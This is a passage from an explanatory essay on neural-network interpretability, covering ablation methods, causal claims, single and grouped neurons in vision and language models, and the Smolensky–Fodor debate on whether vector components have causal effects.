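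So ablating a part may have little effect because the part does nothing, but there are at least three other possible explanations: the part has a duplicate, another part takes over when it is missing, or the rest of the model happens to compensate.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Removing a part of a neural network, unlike removing a resistor from a radio, means replacing its activation with some other number, and researchers have to choose which. In zero ablation, they set the activation to zero. In mean ablation, they use the part's average activation over many texts. In resampled ablation, they use the part's activation when the model runs on a different text.

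These can give very different results for the same part. Suppose a part's activation is 10 for English text and 12 for German text. A later step subtracts 10 from the activation and adds the result to the scores of German words, so German words gain 2 points in German text and nothing in English text. If half the texts are German, the average activation is 11.

| Activation used | Value | Added to German words in German text | Added to German words in English text |
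|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 or 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Mean | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled from an English text | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from a German text | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Zero ablation makes the part look very important, even in English text, where it normally adds nothing. Most of this effect comes from removing the constant 10, which contains no information about the language. The later step depended on that constant, much as the radio depended on its resistor.

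Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes the information. But the part's activation is never 11 in normal use, and a later step more complicated than a subtraction might respond strangely to that value. Resampling always uses an activation that occurs in normal use, but the result depends on the text it comes from. Replacing a German text's activation with one from another German text changes nothing, so a researcher who resamples at random will miss the effect half the time. A better replacement comes from a text that differs in the relevant way, such as the same sentence in English.

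The right method depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to delete the part to save memory should look at the zero row, unless they also adjust the later step. A researcher who wants to know whether the model uses the part's information about language should look at the difference between the last two rows.

Two papers can both report "mean ablation" of a head and have removed different things. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing other names. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* also describes its method as mean ablation, but it makes the head attend equally to the current position and every earlier one, rather than fixing its output at an average over many texts. The head can still pass on information but no longer selects where it comes from.

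Wimsatt's list includes the mistake of ignoring damage done by the experiment itself, which is a risk in ablating a language model. If an artificial activation disrupts later layers, the model may fail at a task even though the ablated part contributes nothing to it. The 5% drop in GPT-2 comes from one kind of ablation on one kind of sentence, and a different replacement activation might have given a different figure.

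### What an ablation can establish

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about neural networks using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Claims on the lowest rung are about association, or whether A goes together with B. Those on the middle rung are about intervention, or whether changing A changes B. Those on the top rung are about counterfactuals, or whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

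Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Suppose researchers can predict from the activations in one layer whether the model will refuse. They can conclude that the layer contains information about the refusal, but not that it determines whether the model refuses. An earlier layer might have detected something else about the request that affects both the activations and the refusal.

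Now suppose that the researchers change the activations and the model refuses more or less often. They may conclude that this intervention affects refusals under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist when users find new ways around the model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues apply the same standard to circuit ablations. If removing a circuit changes the model's behaviour on some prompts, this shows that that kind of removal affects behaviour on those prompts, but not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

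This is a weaker claim than "the function of P is to do F", which goes beyond the result of one intervention. To say what P contributes, researchers need evidence about how P operates, such as the copying test for the name movers or the pattern of errors in the sums. They also have to look for other parts that do the same thing before they can say that the function is P's alone.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though a magnet would reveal that one is magnetised. The pair of duplicates and the main part with its backup are in the same equivalence class as long as researchers only remove parts and check whether the system succeeds. Doing more removals won't distinguish them, however many prompts the researchers use, but recording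 B's activity will.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about the top rung, which covers claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out. They think such claims are mostly impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. That seems too strong for a single, fully specified change. A researcher who has the model can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see the result, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug. If a user has tricked a chatbot into giving harmful advice, the researcher can try changes until one produces a refusal. But the researcher can't infer that the same change would work on the next prompt, where another route through the model may produce the same advice.

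## Single neurons in artificial networks

Physiologists labelled single cells in the brain long before anyone labelled the neurons of a language model. In 1972 Horace Barlow gave this work a theory, which he called a neuron doctrine for psychology. He proposed that only a few of the cells at the higher stages of perception are active at any moment, and that each stands for something about as specific as the meaning of a word. A familiar face would activate several of these cells rather than one reserved for that face.

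Some later recordings seemed to go further than Barlow. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues recorded single cells in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One patient had a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to almost nothing else the patient saw. Another had a cell that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. But each patient saw only about a hundred pictures, so these cells might also respond to things the patients were not shown.

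Other brain cells have no simple label. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. Many cells responded to particular combinations of picture, order and type of task, a property called mixed selectivity. These cells can be useful because they are mixed. Suppose cell A is active for a certain picture, cell B for a certain task, and the monkey should respond when exactly one of them is active. A later cell that only adds up weighted inputs from A and B can't signal when to respond. It can if it also receives input from a cell C that is active only when both A and B are, because A + B − 2C equals 1 when exactly one of A and B is active and 0 otherwise.

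Neuroscientists can rarely switch off a single human brain cell to see what changes, but anyone with a copy of an artificial network can do this to any of its neurons. Claims about artificial neurons can therefore draw on three kinds of evidence:

- what activates the neuron;
- what changes later in the network when someone changes the neuron's activation;
- whether other neurons do the same thing.

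Nobody can establish that a neuron has a distinguishing function without the last kind of evidence, which is also the rarest.

### Units for trees, snow and aeroplanes

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as runways and ski resorts. A unit in this network is one small calculation repeated at every position in the image, and its activations form a rough map of where it responds.

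To label a unit, the researchers found the image regions where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate model had marked where various objects, materials and colours appeared. For each of these, the researchers divided the area it shared with the unit's regions by the total area the two covered. If a unit's regions cover 10 squares of a picture, an aeroplane covers 20, and they share 5, the score is 5/25, or 20%. The researchers gave each unit the label with the highest score.

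The network had been trained only to name scenes, but many of its units matched objects. One unit overlapped with aeroplanes by only 9%, yet a simple threshold on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises an earlier version of this method because even the best units shown had overlaps of at most 30%, and few units in the supposedly most interpretable network exceeded 4%. The overlaps are low partly because of how they are scored. If trees cover 10% of the total picture area and a unit counts as active in only 1% of it, the overlap can't exceed 10%, even if the unit responds only to trees. The paper also makes the more serious criticism that a match between a unit and a concept doesn't show that the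 network uses the unit for anything to do with that concept.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. According to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found the opposite when they scored units against a fixed list of concepts. Their comparison is more systematic because it uses a fixed list, but it can only detect concepts on that list.

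Bau and colleagues removed units to get the missing evidence about their effects. They ranked the 512 units in the last of these layers by how much removing each one harmed the network's ability to recognize ski resorts, and then removed them in groups.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (guessing gives 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
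| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for the other scenes were similar. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

The snow unit detects snow, and the network uses this to recognise ski resorts. That doesn't make it a ski-resort unit, any more than the carry transistor was a Donkey Kong transistor. Without the top 20 units, the remaining 492 could barely recognise a ski resort, so they contained no adequate backup for the 20 as a group. The layer did have some apparent duplicates, since more than one unit matched "aeroplane" and more than one matched "head".

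Bau and colleagues also tested a network that generates pictures of churches. Turning off 20 tree units removed more than half of the tree area, and the network filled in the parts of buildings the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The effect of activating door units therefore depends on the rest of the picture.

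### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons with clear preferences matter more than neurons without them. They measured a unit's preference with an index that neuroscientists use for brain cells:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

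If a unit's average activation is 9 for pictures of cats and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A unit that is active only for cats scores 1, and one that is equally active for every class scores 0.

The researchers set each unit's activation to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a much larger image network, selective units were also no more important than other units.

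This need not contradict the ski-resort result, because the two teams measured different things. Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy across all classes together. If a network has 365 equally common classes, destroying its ability to recognise one of them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, so a unit could be vital for recognising ski resorts and hardly affect overall accuracy. Snow and tree units are also useful for many scenes, so they may not be selective for any single class. Morcos and colleagues mention that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features such as these.

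That can't be the whole explanation, because losing one class out of ten would be easy to notice. Another possibility is that selective units often have duplicates. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later study that confirmed the result for units removed one at a time, but found that selectivity was mildly useful when many units were removed together, as one would expect if they had duplicates.

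Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised another problem. Removing a unit from a finished network shows how a network that developed with that unit performs without it, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. They therefore added a term to the loss that penalised selectivity during training, and in one image classifier they could reduce it by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, found that selective neurons are important during the first few passes through the training data. Some selective neurons in a finished network may therefore be left over from a stage when they mattered more.

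Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised examples with random labels were much more sensitive to losing units than networks that had learned general patterns. Among 200 networks with the same design and training data, those that did best on new pictures were also the least affected by losing units. If this holds generally, the networks that work best have the fewest indispensable neurons.

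### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim about a single neuron in a language model comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), which predates the transformer models behind today's chatbots. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, without labels showing whether a review was favourable. Yet one neuron's activation fell into two groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096.

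The neuron also affected what the network wrote. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the researchers held its activation at a positive or negative value while the network wrote, which produced recognisably favourable or unfavourable reviews. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) uses the same method, with values of +1 and −1, to control the tone of fake reviews.

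The neuron tracks sentiment and can change it, but it isn't the only one that carries information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained classifiers on the network's activations with this neuron left out. Accuracy hardly fell, and sometimes rose. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. The activations also depended heavily on how a review ended, which is a weakness in a detector of overall opinion.

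This is good evidence that information about sentiment is spread widely through the network. It is weaker evidence about the neuron's function, because a classifier can use information that the network never uses. To find out whether the network depends on the other neurons when it generates reviews, someone would have to change them too and read the results.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

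In 2023 the AI company Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In a well-known earlier case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Such neurons were common. A rater who didn't know which was which scored the small model's neurons much lower for interpretability than the features Anthropic had extracted from the same layer. Cammarata says in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread, and proposed explaining each one in several parts.

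All of this is evidence about what activates a neuron, and it can be misleading even when a neuron appears to have only one meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took a neuron in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and collected the sentences in one large dataset that activated it most. The sentences had an obvious pattern, but when they repeated this with another dataset, the same neuron appeared to have a different meaning.

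To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron responds to any long list of names. In film reviews, the sentences that activate it most would be cast lists, and a researcher might label it "actors". In sports reports, they would be team sheets, and the label would be "football players". Each label would fit its own dataset perfectly. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to common datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. They recommend using several datasets.

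Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and admitted that their method "explains correlations, not mechanisms". Cammarata, who started the project, now says that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gave the same descriptions two stricter tests. The first checks whether the neuron is active for everything the description covers and for nothing else, so the label "years" fails if the neuron misses some years or responds to other numbers. The second checks whether the neuron carries the concept to the output, by intervening on its activation and seeing whether the model behaves as if the concept had changed. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no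 causal effect on the second.

Another way to find labels is to start with a concept and look for neurons that track it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect a property of a text from only one or a few neurons. This method finds neurons that are very informative about the property, but they may also respond to other things.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. They scored each neuron by the chance that it would be more active for a random text with the phrase than for a random text without it, and the best neurons averaged 0.988. But the phrase almost never appeared in the texts that activated these neurons most. A neuron that responds to legal language in general could score well on "supreme court", because most random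 texts aren't about law.

### Knowledge neurons

In 2022 Dai and colleagues claimed that certain neurons in BERT store facts, and called them knowledge neurons. For a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa", they estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly for many wordings of the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact on average. Setting the activations of these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by about 31%.

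This design is more careful than collecting the texts that most activate a neuron. The varied wording helps exclude neurons that respond to a particular phrasing, and the researchers tested effects in both directions. But a 29% fall in probability doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. If "Ottawa" had a probability of 60% and "Toronto" 10%, the model would still answer "Ottawa" after that 60% fell to about 43%.

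In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues (2024) made this criticism and a more general one. They used the same method to look for neurons behind points of grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these", and found them just as easily. The method therefore finds neurons that make some word more likely in some context, and a fact is only one reason a word might be likely. It doesn't pick out a special kind of neuron that stores knowledge. They also found that edits to a model's facts often didn't carry over to questions that reversed the relation or used a synonym.

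More recent work supports part of the original idea. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. On this evidence, the model's knowledge of Ottawa depends on many neurons rather than on four that do nothing else. Each contributes something relevant, and people can often tell what it is.

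### Small groups of neurons

Interest in neurons began to revive with experiments on groups of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the choice. They then left the top neurons unchanged and replaced the activation of each remaining neuron with its average. They also did the reverse.

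A set of about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each position in the text where it acts) passed both tests almost perfectly. The model still preferred the right verb when only these neurons were intact, and lost that preference when only the others were. There was therefore no large reserve of duplicate neurons that could do the job. A set of learned features had to be about as large to do as well. Earlier researchers had mostly studied a layer's output, which mixes the contributions of its neurons, and so had needed sets about 100 times larger.

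Groups like this can also keep many of the same neurons as training continues. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks the neurons that give at least half of the control over verb agreement in the model Pythia-1B. There were 42 of them after 8,000 training steps and 21 after 18,000, all of which had been among the 42. The group was back up to 41 neurons at step 50,000, and 18 of the 21 were still in it at the end of training.

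The clearest experiment on whether different neurons do the same job is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were repeatedly influential together across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without these neurons, the model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

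The researchers measured damage with KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after a change. It is 0 if nothing changes. If the model had been certain of a word, a KL divergence of 0.69 would mean that the word's probability had halved, and 5 would mean that it had fallen below 1%. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99 on a sample of prompts ending in "an". Removing the other 86,010 neurons in those layers, except for four that are active nearly all the time, gave only 0.053.

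The researchers then tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons, with the other neurons in the six layers still removed. The table gives some of the averages and identifies each neuron by its layer.

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 alone | 0.68 |
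| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect by itself, but the other five are sufficient without it. This resembles the alarm with five pressure sensors, except that the neurons contribute unequally. A researcher who removed neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of the six mattered.

By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is a good candidate for a distinguishing function within its group. But the researchers apparently ran this test, too, with the other neurons in those layers already removed, so it can't show whether a neuron outside the group would have compensated for the loss.

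It is also unclear how much of the model works through small groups of neurons. The groups the researchers found could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The researchers say their method may have missed other groups. It analyzes only the last position in the text, for example, and assigns each neuron to just one group per run.

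### The case for neurons, and the replies

In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons too quickly. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In a preliminary study of the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata explains that these numbers depend on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations are included. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

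Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that how easy a neuron is to interpret depends on how strongly it is activated. In the model they tested, neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, but neurons were noticeably harder to interpret than features when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Both sides of the argument about polysemantic neurons can therefore be describing the same neurons accurately.

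In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether weak activations can be ignored. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. For each prediction, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the passages that activate a specialised neuron. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description alone, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by the removal. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more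 strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. These results are much better than those of Bills and colleagues, and the substitution test covers the neuron's effects as well as its activations. Tigges and colleagues still say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap look instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, whatever activated it. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone who saw only the texts that activate it would think it was polysemantic, and an automatic description of those texts doesn't mention "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

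Like the hypothetical German neuron, the John neuron has one function or two depending on what "function" means. The word can mean what the neuron adds, or what that addition contributes to a particular capacity, such as recalling the author of a Gospel.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each one needed on every token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. According to the reply, Tigges and colleagues also left one expert, which is always on, untouched. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons.

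This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a prediction neuron by neuron, because nobody can check 286,000 labels for each word. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong. The low share doesn't show that they are right either, since a neuron that matters on only a few tokens could still have a different function on each.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that people took up this kind of research partly to anticipate unexpected and harmful behaviour in new situations. That makes the lesson of the BERT illusion more pressing. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. A label that covers nearly all of a neuron's activity in ordinary text may leave out exactly the rare case that a safety researcher is looking for.

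### Which claims hold up

The studies supply very different amounts of each kind of evidence.

| Claim | What activates the neurons | What they change | Whether others do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for trees and snow | Overlap with marked objects | Tested by removing and activating units | Tested for groups of 20 |
| Selective units matter no more than others | Selectivity index | Tested by removal | Later tests removed many units together |
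| Sentiment neuron | Separates good and bad reviews | Tested by fixing its value | Others carry the same information |
| Neuron for citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean | Texts that activate it | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL | High error rates | Little or no effect | Not tested |
| Knowledge neurons | Several wordings of each fact | Modest effects in both directions | Later work found many contributors |
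| Verb agreement in Llama | Pairs of sentences | Tested by removal | Tested for the whole group |
| Six neurons for words after "an" | Active almost only after "an" | Tested by removal | Tested in every combination |

Claims about groups of neurons have the best support. In tests, the rest of the layer, or of several layers, couldn't replace the 20 units for ski resorts, the 200 or so neurons for verb agreement or the six for words after "an". Claims about what a single neuron responds to are often right for its strongest activations but much less reliable for the rest. No experiment described here establishes that a single neuron in an intact language model has a function that every other neuron lacks. The sentiment neuron looked like the best example, but a check of the other neurons undermined it.

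How much copies of a neuron matter depends on what the neuron is used for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. A detector works just as well if the model contains ten copies of the neuron, but deleting knowledge requires removing every copy. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and found that most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the facts rather than removed them.

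## Smolensky's vectors: whether a component of a pattern can do anything

Researchers can identify each of the six neurons for words after "an". Identifying a component is harder when a layer stores several patterns by adding them together. If the activation vector is the sum of a pattern for John and a pattern for Mary, each neuron holds one number that combines both patterns, and no neuron holds John's part separately. In the 1990s philosophers argued about whether a component such as John's pattern can cause anything. If it can't, it contributes nothing to any capacity, so it has no function on the causal-role account.

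The argument began in 1988, when Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks. They pointed out that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and called this property systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts consist of reusable symbols, as sentences consist of words. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without such symbols leaves systematicity unexplained, and that a network with them is just another way to build a symbol-processing machine. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky tried to escape this dilemma by storing structures as sums of vectors.

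### "John loves Mary" in four numbers

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles, each with something that fills it. In the string "aba", for example, "a" fills the first and third positions and "b" fills the second. One can also define the roles by neighbours, so that "b" fills the role of standing between two "a"s. But this second scheme can't distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa", because both strings contain the same combinations of letter and neighbours. Anyone describing a structure this way therefore has to choose how to divide it into parts before considering any neurons.

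Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role, which gives a longer vector called the tensor product (written ⊗). The vector for the whole structure is the sum of these products. Suppose that John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" is then:

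John ⊗ lover = (2, 2, 1, 1)

Mary ⊗ loved one = (1, −1, 3, −3)

Sum = (3, 1, 4, −2)

"Mary loves John" comes out as (3, −1, 4, 2). Without the roles, adding the two names would give (3, 4) for both sentences.

The sum still contains all the information. Averaging the first two numbers gives 2 and averaging the last two gives 1, so the lover is (2, 1), which is John. Half the difference within each pair gives (1, 3), which is Mary.

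This works because neither role vector is a multiple of the other. More generally, Smolensky avoids confusion by using linearly independent vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many neurons as vectors. For some sets of structures, no choice of vectors prevents confusion. Together, the strings "ax" and "by" contain the same letters in the same positions as "ay" and "bx", so a memory that stored two strings by adding their vectors would hold the same numbers for either pair.

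### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Nobody can write the sentence "John loves Mary" without writing the word "John". In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made this the test of a genuine, or "Classical", constituent. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their condition that a constituent must occur whenever the whole expression occurs. John's component fails the test, because the four neurons can hold (3, 1, 4, −2) without any neurons ever holding (2, 2, 1, 1). Their argument is roughly this:

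Premise 1: Something that doesn't occur has no effects.

Premise 2: When the neurons hold the sum, its components need not occur.

Conclusion: The components need not have any effect on what happens next.

They also accused Smolensky of confusing having a structure with representing one. A catalogue number, for example, can represent a sentence without containing any of its words.

Another of their objections is that a vector can be split in more than one way. (3, 1, 4, −2) is the sum of (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 4, −2), but also of infinitely many other pairs, most of which mean nothing. Guarini (1996) replies in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that one could also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A symbol-processing machine cuts it at the spaces because of how it is wired, and a network built to Smolensky's plan is similarly wired to work with particular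 roles and fillers.

This is a good reply for a network that somebody designed. But training doesn't produce a list of roles and fillers, so researchers who look for meaningful directions in a language model have to infer from what the model does how its vectors split into components.

Fodor and McLaughlin also complained that connectionism permits systematicity without guaranteeing it. Someone could wire a network so that it can represent one sentence only if it can also represent something unrelated, such as the last of the Mohicans. Hadley notes that if this criticism is right, it is doubtful whether any existing network would do better than Smolensky's. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, answers that a brain could also have been wired differently, and that what matters is whether normal development reliably produces a systematic mind. That seems right, but it concerns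 how networks come to have their components and leaves open whether the components do anything.

### Chords, coins and reversed sentences

Smolensky compared his vectors to musical chords. A chord reaches the ear as one complicated wave, but people can hear the separate notes in it. Tetzlaff's dissertation on honeybee navigation, *Bee-ing There* (2006), defends Fodor and McLaughlin at length. Tetzlaff replies to Smolensky that the separate sound waves exist and pass through one another unchanged, whereas a vector's components may never have existed.

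The comparison is better than Tetzlaff allows. A loudspeaker can play a recorded chord with a single cone moving in one complicated way, and people still hear the notes. One could divide the wave mathematically in many other ways, but the inner ear divides it into notes because different places along the ear respond to different pitches. So the notes can have separate effects without separate sources, but only because the ear is built to separate them.

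*Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand 1991) borrows another example from the philosopher Martin Davies. A drinks machine accepts four kinds of coin. Round coins produce coffee and square ones tea, while red coins add milk and blue ones don't. A round red coin therefore buys coffee with milk. The coin's redness has its own effect because one mechanism in the machine responds to colour and another to shape, even though the redness isn't a piece that could be cut off the coin.

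Terry Horgan and John Tienson similarly suggested that John's component needn't cause anything itself, as long as the *fact* that the vector has this component does. Tetzlaff objects that this isn't a physical fact, since two vectors with the same component needn't share any particular physical property. The objection may hold for the fact that John is somewhere in the sentence, because John contributes (2, 2, 1, 1) as lover and (2, −2, 1, −1) as loved one. But in every vector with John as the lover, the first two numbers average 2 and the last two average 1, and a later neuron can respond to an average as easily as to one number.

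Other defenders of connectionism suggested that components count as causes if they occurred earlier and helped to produce the sum. Tetzlaff points out that a network would process a vector in the same way even if the vector had arisen by accident. The components' history therefore doesn't explain the processing, just as the miraculous lion's heart doesn't need ancestors to pump blood.

Robert Matthews argued that components must be real causes by Fodor's own standards, because nobody can explain the behavior of Smolensky's networks without referring to them. Suppose a network has to turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". One can explain this as extracting both people's vectors, swapping their roles and adding up the new products. But with the vectors above, the network only needs to flip the signs of the second and fourth numbers, turning (3, 1, 4, −2) into (3, −1, 4, 2). The same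 two flips reverse the sentence for any other pair of names, and the network never holds John's vector or Mary's.

Tetzlaff makes this point in general terms. The matrices that would extract and rebuild the parts can be multiplied and added into a single matrix, which is the only one the network applies. The components explain why the result is the reversed sentence, but they needn't do anything to bring it about. Smolensky later described such explanations as "acausal", and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, compared this to the offer of a free lunch. Fodor's comparison is too harsh, because without the roles and fillers we couldn't explain why flipping two signs reverses a sentence. But Tetzlaff is right that such an explanation doesn't show that the components are causes.

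Chalmers showed that a trained network can do something similar. He used 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive versions. One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and to recover the words from them. A second network learned from 75 example pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive version. It then converted all 50 remaining sentences correctly, and a version trained to turn passive into active did equally well. Neither version extracted the individual words along the way.

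Lormand had argued that a network without separate symbols must either rebuild them before it can apply a general rule or learn each case separately. Chalmers's result is evidence against this, at least for one simple rule and a tiny vocabulary. The experiment shows that the whole vector's effects depend on the structure of the sentence, but it doesn't show that a component of the vector produced those effects. The compressed vectors aren't simple sums like Smolensky's, and Chalmers says that a word has no fixed pattern in such a network, because the pattern varies with the word's position.

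Neither side persuaded the other. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major defender of the symbolic view had conceded in print that a network had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and McLaughlin was still defending the challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009). Aydede thinks both sides put too much weight on whether the parts are explicitly present. Logicians can write the same formula in many notations, and Aydede would count a network's vectors as another notation if the network's processes respond to their structure.

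### What the next layer reads

An even smaller example shows what each side gets right. Suppose that two neurons have activations of 4 and 2. One can split this vector into what each neuron holds, or into two patterns that each involve both neurons:

(4, 2) = 4(1, 0) + 2(0, 1)

(4, 2) = 3(1, 1) + 1(1, −1)

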